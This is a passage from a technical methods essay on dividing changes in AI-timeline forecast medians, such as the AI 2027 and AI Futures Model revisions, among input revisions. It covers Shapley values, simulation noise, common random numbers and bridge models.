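Adding each revision alone misses the jump in the median because no single revision takes the fast share past 50%. Removing each one alone also misses it because the other two keep the share above 50%. When the revisions are applied in sequence, the second one always crosses 50% and gets more than five years of credit. Each of the three revisions comes second in a third of the orders, so their Shapley values are nearly equal, although C changed only two thirds as many runs as A.

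A large revision can also leave the median of the same forecast unchanged. If 48% of runs are fast, moving every fast run two years earlier leaves the median at 2035.8 but raises the chance of arrival by 2028 from zero to 48%.

### How close the *AI 2027* forecast came to this

In the April 2025 version of the *AI 2027* forecast, 45% of Lifland's runs and 40% of Jurkovic's followed a superexponential trend. Their central estimates show how far the shapes can pull the dates apart. Lifland's central requirement for a superhuman coder was a time horizon of 10 years, with 2,000 working hours to a year, starting from 15 minutes. That takes about 16.3 doublings, and the first doubling takes 4.5 months. On an exponential trend the total is about 73 months. On a superexponential trend it is about 37, and it can never exceed 45 however long the required horizon, because doubling times that shrink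 by a tenth each time add up to ten times the first one. (These figures leave out the speed-up that AI gives to research, which shortens both.)

If all of Lifland's superexponential runs had arrived early, they would have supplied 45 of the 50 percentage points needed to reach the median. The median date would then have depended on how soon the fastest eleventh of the other runs arrived, and adding a few points to the superexponential share would have changed it a lot.

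The actual forecast was smoother than the invented one because its other inputs were also uncertain. The 80% range for the doubling time ran from 2.5 to 9 months. An exponential run that starts with a doubling time of 2.5 months needs about 41 months, and a superexponential run that starts with one of 9 months needs about 74, so the two groups overlap. In May 2025 Lifland lowered the share of runs that start out superexponential to 25% in the time-horizon model and let the chance of a switch to superexponential growth rise as the horizon lengthens. This moved the median five months later in that model and one month earlier in the forecast's other model, both much less than the six-year jump above.

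The trend's shape changes the date more in the newer AI Futures Model. With Kokotajlo's inputs, a purely exponential trend delays the full automation of coding by five years, to 2034, though he says the faster doubling time of recent years would bring it back to 2030. METR found that the input controlling the trend's shape could move the model's date from 2028 to 2049. Forecasters who split probability between such values, or mix whole methods by weight as Lifland and colleagues did in 2026, should check how many runs arrive near the median.

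### Breaking down the chance of arrival by a date

The chance of arrival by a fixed date is easier to divide. If w is the share of fast runs, and F(t) is the fraction of a group of runs that has arrived by date t, then

P(t) = w × F_fast(t) + (1 − w) × F_slow(t)

P(t) is linear in w, so each extra point in the fast share adds the same amount to P(t), regardless of earlier changes to the share. In the three-revision example, A, B and C add 1.5, 1.5 and 1 points to the chance of arrival by 2030 in whatever order they are applied, so one-at-a-time changes, sequential substitution and Shapley values all give the same answer. A revision that affects only 4% of runs can change the chance of arrival by any date by at most 4 points, but there is no such limit on how far it can move the median.

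Interactions return when a revision changes the dates within a group. Suppose the forecasters raise the fast share from 48% to 52% and also move the fast runs one year earlier, to 2027–2029. The chance of arrival by 2029 was 24%. The higher share alone adds 2 points and the earlier dates alone add 24, but together they add 28, because the extra fast runs also arrive earlier. The interaction of 2 points is small compared with the total.

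A breakdown in percentage points requires the analyst to choose dates, and a revision that doesn't change the probability by 2030 might greatly change the probability by 2050. Reporting several dates fixed in advance solves most of this problem. Epoch AI already reports the results of its Direct Approach model this way, so this kind of breakdown would suit it well.

A simulation's forecast curve gives both the probability of a milestone by a given year and the year by which the milestone reaches a given probability. People's judgements of these two quantities are less consistent. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the answers differed greatly depending on which quantity the question asked for. An analyst shouldn't convert a change in surveyed medians into a change in probability, or the reverse, without the original answers.

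### Approximate methods for medians

Economists who study wages have a tool for turning changes in probability into changes in a median. Firpo, Fortin and Lemieux (2009), in *Unconditional Quantile Regressions*, used the recentered influence function, which gives each observation a value that measures its pull on a chosen quantile. For a median arrival date it is

RIF = m + (0.5 − I) / f(m)

Here m is the old median, and I is 1 for a run that arrives by m and 0 for a run that doesn't. f(m) is the density at the median, meaning the share of all runs that arrive per year around that date. The average of this value over the old runs is m. The average over the revised runs estimates the new median:

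new median ≈ m − (P_new(m) − 0.5) / f(m)

P_new(m) is the revised forecast's probability of arrival by the old median date. The formula measures how much probability has moved to the early side of the old median and converts it into years. Because it uses an average, the credits for several changes to the mixture add up.

When 40% of runs are fast, the two-group forecast has a median of 2038.3 and a density there of 3% of runs a year. Raising the fast share to 41% adds 0.83 percentage points to the chance of arrival by 2038.3, so the formula predicts that the median moves 0.28 years earlier, which matches the true shift. But when the fast share rises from 48% to 52%, the formula predicts a move of 1.5 years and the median actually moves 5.8 years earlier. Applied in reverse from the 52% forecast, the formula predicts a shift of only 0.15 years.

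The formula uses the density at a single date, so it works only if the density stays about the same between the old median and the new one. Here the density is 2.6% a year at the old median, 26% at the new one and zero for the five years between. A quick check is to compare the densities at the two medians and look for a gap between those dates. Most large revisions of timeline models would fail that check, so rerunning the simulation is safer. The analyst must also estimate the density from a limited number of runs, and the same density determines the median's standard error.

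### Inputs that move together

Inputs are often correlated. If one part of a problem is harder than expected, other parts probably will be too. Lifland and Jurkovic's second model starts from AI that has mastered a benchmark of AI research tasks and adds up the time needed to close several remaining gaps, such as handling large codebases and working without feedback. In each run, the program draws a bell-curve value for each gap, with a correlation of 0.7 between the values. It converts each value to a percentile and uses the length at that percentile of the gap's own distribution. The correlation and the distributions can therefore be changed independently.

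The correlation between gaps can move the median even when the distribution of each gap stays the same. Suppose there are two gaps, each equally likely to take 1, 3 or 9 months. If they are independent, the nine possible totals are 2, 4, 4, 6, 10, 10, 12, 12 and 18, with a median of 10. If they are perfectly correlated, the totals are 2, 6 and 18, with a median of 6. This matches the total from setting each gap to its median (3 + 3), because perfectly correlated gaps take their middle values in the same run. Independence gives a higher median here because one long gap is enough to make the total long.

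When forecasters revise one correlated input, the analyst should keep that input's percentile in each run and read the new value off the new distribution. Drawing the new values independently would also change the correlation, and the analyst would attribute the effects of both changes to the input. Rothe's *Decomposing the Composition Effect* (2015) separates these two kinds of change for differences between groups, such as workers' wages in two periods. Its breakdown has a direct contribution from each variable's distribution, interactions between the distributions, and a "dependence effect" for the change in how the variables relate to one another.

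Forecasters can treat the correlation as another input. Suppose they shorten the second gap to 1, 2 or 4 months and change the correlation from zero to perfect. Shortening the gap alone moves the median from 10 months to 5, changing the correlation alone moves it to 6, and both changes together move it to 5. The Shapley values are −3 months for the gap and −2 for the correlation.

"Holding the other inputs fixed" also becomes ambiguous when inputs are correlated. If the two original gaps are perfectly correlated and the analyst sets one at 9 months, the median total is 12 months when the other varies as before and 18 when it follows the first. METR's sensitivity test mostly avoids this ambiguity because it draws nearly all of its parameters independently. The ambiguity matters more in the *AI 2027* forecast. Lifland says that anyone who greatly lowers the starting time horizon should also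 lower the chance that growth is already superexponential, since he thinks the arguments for such growth are stronger at long horizons. Similarly, Kokotajlo wasn't sure he should keep his other inputs unchanged in his purely exponential run, particularly the time horizon needed to automate coding, because a different trend changes how he interprets horizon lengths.

The AI Futures Model correlates the inputs that control how fast AI improves at coding with those that control how fast it improves at research taste, the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. Partly for this reason, runs in which a superhuman coder arrives early tend to have fast progress afterwards. Feedback from research taste is at least as strong as the *AI 2027* model assumed in 17% of all runs, but in 35% of those that reach a superhuman coder in 2027. Kokotajlo isn't sure this link is right, because a later arrival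 would leave time for far more computing power to accumulate, which could make the progress that follows extremely fast. If he weakened the correlation, each input's own distribution would stay the same, so a breakdown that listed only those distributions would miss the resulting shift.

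## Simulation noise and rounding

The medians in the invented examples are exact because the examples are small enough to calculate in full. A real simulation uses a limited number of random draws, so its median varies a little by chance. This noise matters most when the contributions being measured are only a few months each.

### How far chance can move a median

Half of all possible runs arrive by the true median date, but in a sample of N runs the share that does so will be slightly above or below half. The standard error of that share, meaning the typical size of its chance error, is 0.5 / √N, or half a percentage point with 10,000 draws. Dividing by f, the density of arrival dates at the median, converts it to years:

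standard error of the median ≈ 1 / (2 f √N)

The standard error of a simulated median is about 1/(2f√n), where n is the number of draws and f is the fraction of simulated arrival dates that fall in each year around the median. Dong and Nakayama's *A Tutorial on Quantile Estimation via Monte Carlo* gives the general formula for any percentile. If f is 0.05, the standard error is 0.1 year with 10,000 draws and 0.32 year with 1,000. Halving the error takes four times as many draws.

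A shift is the difference between two medians, each with its own noise. If the samples are independent, the two variances add, as in the intervals that *Exploiting the Quantile Optimality Ratio to Obtain Better Confidence Intervals for Quantiles* (2015) gives for comparing percentiles. When the densities are similar, the standard error of the shift is about 1.4 times that of one median, or 0.14 years with 10,000 draws per run and 0.45 years with 1,000. With 1,000 draws, two simulations with identical inputs would differ by about 0.9 years or more roughly one time in twenty. Measuring a one-month shift with a standard error of half a month would take about 115,000 draws per run.

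In its note on its simpler timeline model, METR gives the median date of 99% automation as late 2032 in one place and mid-2032 in another. METR plots 40 sampled trajectories but doesn't state how many draws the median comes from. If about 15% of runs reach 99% automation in each year around the median, which is a guess, the median of 40 draws would have a standard error of about half a year, enough to explain the discrepancy. With 10,000 draws, the standard error would be about 12 days, and loose wording would be a more likely cause.

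The formula requires f, which *Monte Carlo and Quasi-Monte Carlo Density Estimation via Conditioning* (2019) describes as generally difficult to estimate. For a single median, the analyst can avoid estimating f by sorting the 10,000 arrival dates and taking the 4,902nd and 5,098th as the ends of a 95% interval. For the difference between two medians, statisticians have traditionally had to either estimate the density or bootstrap (resample the data), according to Miller's *Likelihood-ratio inference on differences in quantiles* (2024). Miller's test uses only four sorted values from each sample. He designed it for online experiments with separate control and treatment groups, so it suits two simulations with independent draws.

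### Distant dates are noisier

Forecasts of distant milestones usually spread the arrival dates over decades, so few runs fall in any one year and f, the density at the median, is small. In the 10,000 runs of the Takeoff Speeds model, the 20th percentile for full automation is 2032.7, the median is 2043.3 and the 80th percentile is 2070.3. An average of 2.8% of runs reach full automation per year between the 20th percentile and the median, and 1.1% per year between the median and the 80th. f is probably between those two figures, so the standard error of the median is probably between about 0.2 and 0.45 years. The model's website nevertheless reports the median to a tenth of a year.

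The formula fails near a gap in the distribution, such as the one between 2030 and 2035 in the earlier example of fast and slow runs. If 49.5% of runs are fast, the true median is about 2035.2. But the share of fast runs in a sample of 10,000 has a standard error of half a percentage point, so in about one simulation in six, more than half the runs will be fast and the median will be around 2030.

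The chance of arrival by a fixed date doesn't have this problem, because with 10,000 draws its standard error is at most half a percentage point, however flat the distribution is.

### Using the same draws in both runs

Common random numbers can remove much of the noise in a shift. The analyst fills a grid with random numbers between 0 and 1, with one row for each draw and one column for each input, and uses the same grid for every run. For the old forecast, the program treats each number as a percentile and looks up the value at that percentile of the input's old distribution. For a mixed run, it does the same but uses the new distributions for the revised inputs.

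With Epoch AI's revised range for algorithmic progress, a draw with 0.9 in that column gets 0.65 orders of magnitude a year in the old forecast and 0.775 in the new one. A draw with 0.1 gets 0.21 in the old forecast and 0.244 in the new one. If the sample contains too many fast draws, both medians come out too early, and most of the error cancels when the analyst subtracts one from the other.

Suppose the invented model is a simulation with a median of 20 years and a density of 0.05, and the forecasters cut every possible value of the distance D by a quarter. With shared draws, each run's new time to arrival is exactly three quarters of its old one. The measured shift is therefore a quarter of the measured old median, and its standard error is a quarter of the old median's standard error, or 0.025 years. With independent draws, the shift's standard error would be 0.125 years, five times as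 large.

Most revisions also change the order in which the runs arrive. Noise then comes from draws that switch halves, arriving before the median in one forecast and after it in the other. If q is the share of draws that switch and the density is f at both medians, Dong and Nakayama's approximation leads to

standard error of the shift ≈ √(q / N) / f

| Share of draws that switch halves | Standard error with 10,000 draws and f = 0.05 |
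|---|---|
| 1% | 0.02 years |
| 5% | 0.04 years |
| 20% | 0.09 years |
| 50% (same as independent draws) | 0.14 years |
| 100% | 0.20 years |

Using the same random draws before and after a revision (common random numbers) reduces the noise in the median's change if fewer than half of the draws switch from one side of the median to the other. If 5% switch, shared draws are as precise as ten times as many independent ones. *Investigating the effectiveness of Variance Reduction Techniques* (2013) states that the only way to find out whether common random numbers reduced the noise is to repeat the simulation without them, but for a median, counting the draws that switched takes less computation.

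Common random numbers are most useful for small revisions, because the noise usually shrinks along with the revision as fewer draws move from one side of the median to the other. With independent draws, the noise is as large for a small revision as for a large one. Glasserman and Yao (1992), in *Some Guidelines and Guarantees for Common Random Numbers*, prove a similar result for differences between averages.

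### When shared draws don't help

Glasserman and Yao also show that shared draws can't add noise if raising any input's percentile moves the outcome in the same direction in both models. Their proof is for averages, but it also applies to medians because the share of runs with arrival by a given date is itself an average. Timeline models mostly meet the condition, since faster growth makes arrival earlier in both the old and new editions.

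Sharing random draws can sometimes make the shift noisier than independent draws would. Suppose an old edition of the Takeoff Speeds model fixed the requirement for full automation and a new one fixed today's level of automation. The same draw of the gap between slight and full automation would then push the two dates in opposite directions. Wright and Ramsay (1979), in *On the Effectiveness of Common Random Numbers*, found that shared draws produced a negative correlation and raised the variance in simulations of an ordinary inventory model.

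Programmers often share draws by starting both runs from the same seed, the number that determines a random sequence. This works only if both runs use the sequence in the same way. If the new edition adds an input near the start of each draw, every later number goes to a different input. Some sampling methods also discard and redraw values an unpredictable number of times, which puts the two runs out of step. Glasserman and Yao point out that sampling by looking up percentiles takes exactly one random number per value. Giving each input its own column keeps the rest of the grid in place when an input is added.

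Sharing random draws between editions is harder when the model's structure has changed, because the draws for a new input have no counterpart in the old edition. For instance, the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* includes the computing power available for experiments, which its predecessor left out. The analyst can still share the draws for the inputs that both editions use, and Glasserman and Yao find that this can reduce noise even between systems with different structures. But less of the noise cancels when the new inputs have a larger effect on the forecast.

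The old and new forecasts can also use the same random numbers to choose between trend shapes. If the forecasters lower the share of superexponential runs from 45% to 25%, the program can make a run superexponential when its random number is below 0.45 in the old forecast and below 0.25 in the new one. Only the 20% of runs with numbers between those cutoffs then change shape. Many more would change if the program drew new random numbers for the new forecast.

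### Intervals for each credit

A paired bootstrap estimates how much simulation noise remains in each credit. The analyst saves the arrival dates in a table with one row for each draw and one column for each combination of old and new inputs, so three revisions give eight columns. A program picks rows at random, allowing repeats, until it has a new table of the same size, then calculates the eight medians and all the credits from it. It repeats this a thousand times or more without rerunning the timeline model. The middle 95% of the results for each credit is its interval.

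The program must resample whole rows because runs that share random numbers have related errors. *Analyzing Simulation Experiments with Common Random Numbers* accounts for these relationships with a statistical model that allows a different covariance for every pair of runs. Resampling whole rows preserves the relationships, so the analyst doesn't have to model them. Shuffling each column separately would destroy them and usually make the intervals too wide.

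The analyst can also use the resampled tables to estimate how often simulation noise would reverse a ranking, by counting the tables in which the order flips. In the invented model, the Shapley value of D is only 0.24 years larger than that of the algorithmic rate a. If the eight runs were simulations with 1,000 independent draws each and a density of 0.05, the standard error of that gap would be 0.32 years, and the order would flip more than one time in five. With 10,000 draws each, it would flip about one time in a hundred.

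These intervals cover only the noise from a limited number of draws. They don't show whether the forecasters chose sensible values for the inputs, so a narrow interval isn't evidence that a credit is right.

### How noise builds up over many runs

The methods for dividing a shift combine the medians in different ways, so the same noise in each median affects their results differently. The table assumes independent draws and a standard error of 0.1 year for every median.

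| Result | Medians used | Standard error (years) |
|---|---|---|
| One-at-a-time change, or one step of a sequence | 2 | 0.14 |
| Shapley value with two revised inputs | 4 | 0.10 |
| Shapley value with three revised inputs | 8 | 0.07 |
| Shapley value with ten revised inputs | 1,024 | 0.02 |
| Interaction between two inputs | 4 | 0.20 |
| Interaction among three inputs | 8 | 0.28 |
| Sum of ten one-at-a-time changes, minus the total shift | 12 | 0.96 |

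Shapley values are less noisy than single changes because they average over many comparisons, although they also use far more draws in total. Interactions are noisier because the analyst adds and subtracts whole medians without averaging. The three-way interaction in the invented model is −0.30 years, which would be barely larger in magnitude than its standard error with 10,000 draws per run.

The last row is the most likely to mislead. All ten changes start from the same old forecast, so if chance makes that median 0.1 year too late, every revision seems to bring arrival forward by an extra 0.1 year, and the sum is a year too large. An analyst who compared this sum with the total shift could report a year of overlap between revisions that don't interact. Common random numbers reduce this error, as does using many more draws for the old forecast than for the others.

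### Rounded figures

Rounding adds an error that extra draws can't reduce. A figure given to the nearest year can be off by half a year in either direction, and a difference between two such figures can be off by a full year. Three items listed as "about 1 year" could be 0.6, 1.0 and 1.4 years, so the rounded figures can't be used to rank them, even though the largest is more than twice the smallest. The December 2025 update to the AI Futures forecast lists items of about 1, 2, 1 and 1 years. These come from median-input runs, which have no sampling noise, but because of rounding only the 2-year item can be distinguished from the others.

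Rounded credits may also fail to add up to the rounded total. Three credits of 1.4 years sum to 4.2 years, but after rounding they appear as three credits of 1 year and a total of 4. A reader could mistake the missing year for an interaction between the revisions.

The four Takeoff Speeds dates are given to the year or part of a year, so each contribution could be off by up to about a year. Revising each input alone gives a shift of 5 years for growth and 8 for the compute requirement, and rounding would not change which is larger. If growth is revised first, the contributions are 5 and 6 years, which are close enough that rounding might change their order.

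Some models round their own output. Epoch AI's Direct Approach model, for example, gives arrival dates in whole years, so a revision that moves the median by four months will seem to move it by a year or not at all. A bootstrap can then give an interval of zero width, because nearly every resample has the same median year. The analyst can recover the fraction of a year by interpolating. If 48% of runs have arrival dates by the end of 2028 and 54% by the end of 2029, the median falls a third of the way through 2029.

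Forecasters can avoid most rounding problems by calculating credits from unrounded medians and rounding only the results, to about the size of their standard errors. A credit with a standard error of 0.07 years can be reported to one decimal place, but if the standard error is 0.45 years, even the nearest half-year is uncertain.

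## Breaking down a shift when the model was also rewritten

All of these methods need runs that mix old and new inputs, but after forecasters rewrite the model, there may be no program that accepts both. In December 2025, AI Futures Project replaced the time-horizon model behind *AI 2027* with the AI Futures Model, and its forecast date for a superhuman coder moved about five years later. The project divided that delay among four causes, so its breakdown is a good test of what an attribution can show after a rewrite.

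### Why the mixed runs may not exist

The old model doubled the time horizon repeatedly until it reached the length required for a superhuman coder. The new model first converts the time-horizon trend into a requirement for effective compute. According to a team member's comment on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, it matches past time horizons to the effective compute that human researchers alone would have produced, then extends that relationship to the required horizon. The model then simulates AI research to determine when effective compute reaches the required amount.

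Some of the new model's inputs, such as experiment compute (the computing power researchers use for experiments), have no old value, so an analyst can't run the new model on the old inputs alone.

Other quantities were inputs in one model and are results in the other. In the old model, the forecasters chose how much AI would speed up research by the time a superhuman coder arrived. Lifland and colleagues note that the new model has no such input for its own coding milestone, because it calculates the speed-up from the rest of the model.

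An input can also keep its name but affect the forecast differently in the new model. For example, both models use the present doubling time of the time horizon. A longer doubling time directly slows the trend in the old model, but in the new one it raises the effective compute that the milestone requires, and the date then depends on how fast effective compute grows.

### Building a bridge model

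The remedy is a bridge model, a single program that can behave like the old model, the new model or a mixture of the two. Building and using one takes four steps:

1. List every difference between the models, including revised values, new parts, changed formulas and corrected errors.
2. Write one program with a switch for each difference, which selects either the old version or the new one.
3. Run the program with every switch set to old, then with every switch set to new, and check that it reproduces both published dates.
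4. Treat each switch as an input revision and apply any of the earlier methods.

Suppose the forecasters in the invented model revise D, c and a as before, but also rewrite the model so that compute growth falls to 0.2 orders of magnitude a year after five years. With the new inputs, the first five years cover 4.5 of the 9 orders of magnitude. The remaining 4.5 take 7.5 years at the slower total rate of 0.6, so arrival is 12.5 years away. A bridge model with one switch for the slowdown supplies the missing runs:

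| Inputs D, c and a | Slowdown switch | Years to arrival |
|---|---|---|
| Old | Off | 20 |
| Old | On | 27.5 |
| New | Off | 10 |
| New | On | 12.5 |

The new published date is 7.5 years earlier than the old one. The slowdown adds 7.5 years with the old inputs but only 2.5 with the new ones, because faster progress leaves less to be done after year five. The slowdown's Shapley value is +5 years, and the revised inputs together account for −12.5 years.

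A switch for the slowdown works better than an extra input with an old and a new value. With the slowdown off, compute keeps growing at c, which is 0.4 in the old forecast and 0.5 in the new one, so no single value can represent "no slowdown".

Reproducing both endpoints is necessary, but it doesn't prove that the mixed runs are right. A program with one switch between the complete old code and the complete new code would pass this test but wouldn't help explain the shift. Two detailed bridges can also match both endpoints and give different results in between. For example, one bridge could start the slowdown after five years and another after 4.5 orders of magnitude of progress. With the new inputs, both start it at the same time and put arrival 12.5 years away. With the old inputs, the second bridge starts it after 7.5 years and puts arrival 26.25 years away instead of 27.5.

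Extra published runs make the test stricter. AI Futures Project published two median-input runs of its old model, which gave January 2027 with a superexponential trend and September 2028 with an exponential one. A good bridge should reproduce both dates. It also has to reproduce the old model's mistakes because they affected the published date, so each corrected bug needs its own switch.

Small differences in settings can make the endpoint test fail. The supplement to AI Futures Project's post gave Lifland's time-horizon requirement as 125 years, while the website showed 130. Lifland said the web app was rounding. The project also corrected the post on 8 January 2026, which moved the new model's superhuman-coder date back slightly. An analyst should record the exact inputs and code version behind each endpoint.

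### Switching off parts of the AI Futures Model

Some parts of a model have a neutral setting that makes them disappear. A commenter's summary of the AI Futures Model gives this formula for the rate at which researchers get experiments done:

X = (αC^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

C is experiment compute and L is coding labour, both adjusted for diminishing returns. ρ sets how easily one can substitute for the other. If α is zero, X equals L, which is close to the old model's assumption that labour alone drives software progress.

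Diminishing returns are harder to switch off. In the new model, software efficiency S grows according to

dS/dt = S^(1−β) × R

where R is research effort and β measures how much harder progress becomes as software improves. Setting β to zero makes the growth rate of S proportional to R, so doubling research effort permanently doubles the growth rate. The old model made the same assumption about the speed-up from AI. But R also includes the work of a growing number of human researchers, so with β at zero, software progress would accelerate even without AI. The analyst needs a further adjustment, such as holding human research effort constant in that part of the calculation.

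The analyst must also decide whether to refit the rest of the model after using a switch. The forecasters set one of the new model's constants to match their estimate of how much AI speeds up coding today. If turning off a part changes the present rate of progress, the shift attributed to the switch includes the effect of breaking that match as well as the effect of removing the part. Refitting each mixed run keeps it consistent with present-day data. The published method should state the refitting rule, because a different rule would change the attribution.

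The AI Futures Model's website has checkboxes that disable some features. These could serve as switches between the old and new models, but a simplified new model can stand in for the old one only if it reproduces the old date. A bridge between the two may not need every detail, since METR found the model's conclusions "fairly robust to simplifications" when it built its own smaller version. But a simplification that barely affects the new date could still affect the difference between the two models.

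### When a change can't be switched alone

A setting in a new part of the model has no effect until that part is turned on, so changing ρ has no effect while α is zero. The simplest solution is to switch the part and its settings together. If readers want separate credit for each, the analyst can average only over orders that turn on the part before changing its settings.

When the new model calculates a quantity that the old model took as an input, the analyst can replace the calculated values with the old ones. In the AI Futures Model, this would mean using the old model's speed-up at each level of effective compute instead of the calculated one. Comparing that run with the normal one measures the effect of the entire new calculation, but it doesn't show how much each input to the calculation contributed.

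If several inputs affect the date only through one intermediate quantity, the bridge can use that quantity instead. Lifland tested this by changing two inputs of the new model separately. Raising the input that sets how much easier each doubling of the time horizon gets, so that the trend was nearly exponential, delayed full automation of coding to January 2040. Raising the present doubling time to 9.5 months instead delayed it to December 2039. In both runs, superintelligence followed four years and two months later. The time-horizon inputs change when later progress starts, and they can also change how efficiently AI does coding tasks at that point. Lifland added the second effect in a correction, having first concluded that only the start time changed. These inputs act only by setting the effective compute requirement, so an analyst could replace the whole time-horizon part with that one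 number.

AI Futures Project used a shared quantity to compare the later stages of its old and new models, which have different inputs. The quantity is b, the length of each doubling of AI's research speed-up relative to the doubling before it. Below 1, progress accelerates. The old model calculated b from an input r, which measured the returns to research:

b = 2^(1/r − 1)

The old values of r, 1.56 and 2.77, give b values of 0.78 and 0.64. The new model replaces 1/r with β/m, where m is the number of times AI's research taste doubles for each doubling of effective compute. With the median values, β = 0.315 and m = 0.248, b is about 1.2, so each doubling takes about 20% longer than the last if only taste improves.

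AI Futures Project ruled out the other ingredients of b and so inferred that most of the difference came from a lower estimate of how fast research taste improves. Even with the same b, progress is faster in the new model than in the old one, because the new model also lets computing power grow.

If none of these methods works, the analyst can treat the whole rewrite as one switch, matching the inputs that really are common to both models and running each model with the old and new values of those inputs. The four runs separate the effect of the revised values from the effect of the rewrite, but they can't show which part of the rewrite mattered.

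### The December 2025 breakdown

AI Futures Project compared its new model with only the time-horizon version of its old one, because that version was simpler than the one that added up gaps between benchmarks and real work. It used the superhuman coder as the milestone for both models, although the new model's headline milestone is the Automated Coder, which has a weaker efficiency requirement. It used Lifland's estimates throughout. The median-input run gave January 2027 in the old model and December 2031 in the new one.

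| Item | Delay | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter updates | About 1 year | Mostly inputs that govern the time-horizon trend |
| Less effect from AI research automation | About 2 years | Diminishing returns to software research, and a smaller speed-up from AI before the superhuman coder |
| Compute and labour | About 1 year | Slower projected growth in the leading project's computing power and human workforce |
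| Experiment compute | About 1 year | The new model counts it as an input to software progress |
| Total | About 5 years | |

Of the one year attributed to parameter updates, 0.6 years came from progress on METR's 80% time horizon being slower than Lifland's old median inputs had predicted. This metric is the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time. The project noted that this left out the strong result from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 on the 50% time horizon, so the 0.6 years depends partly on which measure the forecasters chose.

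### Items that sum exactly

The four rounded items sum to 5 years, and the two runs are 4 years and 11 months apart. This close match doesn't show that the items account for the whole difference, because the unrounded items could sum to anything from 3 to 7 years.

Sequential substitution would produce items that sum to the total. One-at-a-time changes could too, if their interactions were small enough to disappear in rounding, and so could separate estimates that the forecasters adjusted to fit. The post doesn't state an order or explain how the forecasters treated interactions, and it refers readers to supplementary materials for more detail on the changes and their effects.

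Several of the changes probably interact because they weaken the same feedback from AI to research. With a smaller speed-up, AI adds less research. Diminishing returns reduce what the added research achieves, and a shortage of experiment compute limits the benefit of faster coding. If the project measured these changes in sequence, the one measured first probably got more of the credit.

A small calculation with invented numbers shows how large the overlap can be. The equation for software efficiency implies that progress depends on the total research done so far. Suppose that this total is growing by 50% a year and that human researchers alone would reach the milestone in 6 years. By then they would have multiplied the total by 1.5^6, or 11.4. If AI multiplies research effort by u from today, the total after t years is

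1 + u × (1.5^t − 1)

times its present size, and the milestone arrives when this reaches 11.4. Without diminishing returns, AI simply divides the 6 years by u.

| Speed-up from AI | Years without diminishing returns | Years with diminishing returns |
|---|---|---|
| 2× | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 1.5× | 4.0 | 5.1 |

Suppose the old model has a 2× speed-up and no diminishing returns, and the new one has a 1.5× speed-up and diminishing returns. The forecast moves from 3.0 to 5.1 years. If the analyst lowers the speed-up first, that change accounts for 1.0 year of the 2.1-year increase. If the analyst adds diminishing returns first, lowering the speed-up accounts for only 0.6 years.

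### Three changes in the largest item

The two-year item for research automation combines a conceptual correction, which adds diminishing returns, with a bug fix and a change of interpolation method. The bug and the old interpolation method both affected how the old model estimated AI's speed-up between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder.

Under the old method, AI halfway to a superhuman coder in orders of magnitude of effective compute was also halfway there on a log scale of research speed-up. Lifland puts the present speed-up at about 1.1×. If a superhuman coder sped up research by 10× (an illustrative figure), the speed-up at the halfway point would be √(1.1 × 10), or about 3.3×. The new model gives much lower speed-ups for the intermediate stages.

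AI Futures Project attributed half of this difference in speed-up to the bug and half to the more optimistic interpolation method. The bug didn't necessarily cause half of the two-year item, because a given change in speed-up doesn't translate into a fixed number of years and the split leaves out diminishing returns.

Readers would use the three parts differently. They wouldn't want to restore a known bug, but they might reasonably prefer the old interpolation method or expect weaker diminishing returns. A switch for the bug would also show what the old model would have predicted if it had worked as intended. It makes sense to correct errors first because that forecast is the one the authors meant to publish.

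Splitting this item into three and separating the 80% time-horizon result from the other parameter updates would give seven switches, and so 128 combinations. The AI Futures team said one run of its model takes about a second. If a bridge model ran at the same speed, running every combination once with median inputs would take about two minutes. Simulating a median for each combination with 10,000 draws would take about 15 days on one processor, though the analyst could divide the work among many. Most of the analyst's effort would go into building the bridge model.

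### The choice of old model

AI Futures Project measured the delay from the old model's superexponential run. Measuring instead from the exponential run, whose result was September 2028, reduces the delay from almost 5 years to 3.25 years.

An analyst who prefers the exponential baseline can add the trend's shape as a fifth item. In the old model, switching from exponential to superexponential growth moves the date 20 months earlier. The project's four items then move it almost 5 years later, for a net delay of 3.25 years.

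That calculation changes the shape first. Kokotajlo found that an exponential trend delays full automation of coding by 5 years in the new model, three times the 20-month effect in the old model. His inputs and milestone differ from those in the breakdown, but if the effect were similar with Lifland's inputs, changing the shape last would move the date about 5 years earlier. The other four items would then have to add more than 8 years to reach the same net delay of 3.25 years. The baseline therefore affects the size of every item as well as the total.

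The old forecast also had a model that added up gaps. Its median was December 2028, while the time-horizon model's was August 2027, so the delay would be 16 months shorter if measured from the gaps model. The four items wouldn't explain that shorter delay, because the gaps model has different parts and would need its own bridge.

The medians of the project's old and new models were about five years apart, as were the results of their median-input runs, but a breakdown of one gap need not apply to the other. The project also reported that the new model gives a 9% chance of a superhuman coder before the old median date, compared with 50%, by definition, in the old model. The breakdown doesn't divide this 41-point fall among the four causes.

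### Claims the figures can support

The breakdown supports the claim that weaker research automation was the largest item, because rounding alone can't reverse its lead. METR's smaller model gives some independent support, since stronger diminishing returns to software improvement and slower automation delayed its forecast date the most. But METR measured how strongly the date responds to those inputs, not how far AI Futures Project had moved them. Changing the order of substitution could still narrow or remove the lead.

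Rounding makes it impossible to rank the other three items. The more precise figure of 0.6 years for the slower time horizon doesn't help much, because if the parameter updates total between 0.5 and 1.5 years, the rest of those updates could account for −0.1 to 0.9 years.

Whether automation caused most of the delay depends on how the analyst groups the changes. An earlier summary, preserved in the narrated version of *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model*, put the delay at about 3 years, "mostly" because the forecasters expected smaller research speed-ups before full automation. The current summary gives 3–5 years and replaces "mostly" with "in significant part". The two-year item is 40% of the total, which fits the newer wording. Adding the item for experiment compute raises the share to 60%, so "mostly" would be defensible for the modelling of AI research as a whole.

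AI Futures Project also wrote that its modelling improvements changed its views more than new evidence did. The figures are consistent with this. Research automation and experiment compute together account for about 3 years, while the only delay that the project explicitly linked to new measurements is the 0.6 years from the 80% time horizon. The revised projections of compute and labour could count as either evidence or judgement, but even if they and all the parameter updates are counted as evidence, the evidence total is only about 2 years.

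The breakdown applies only to Lifland's inputs. The new model's median for full automation of coding was late 2030 with his inputs and 2029 with Kokotajlo's. Explaining what moved Kokotajlo's date would require putting his old inputs through the bridge too.

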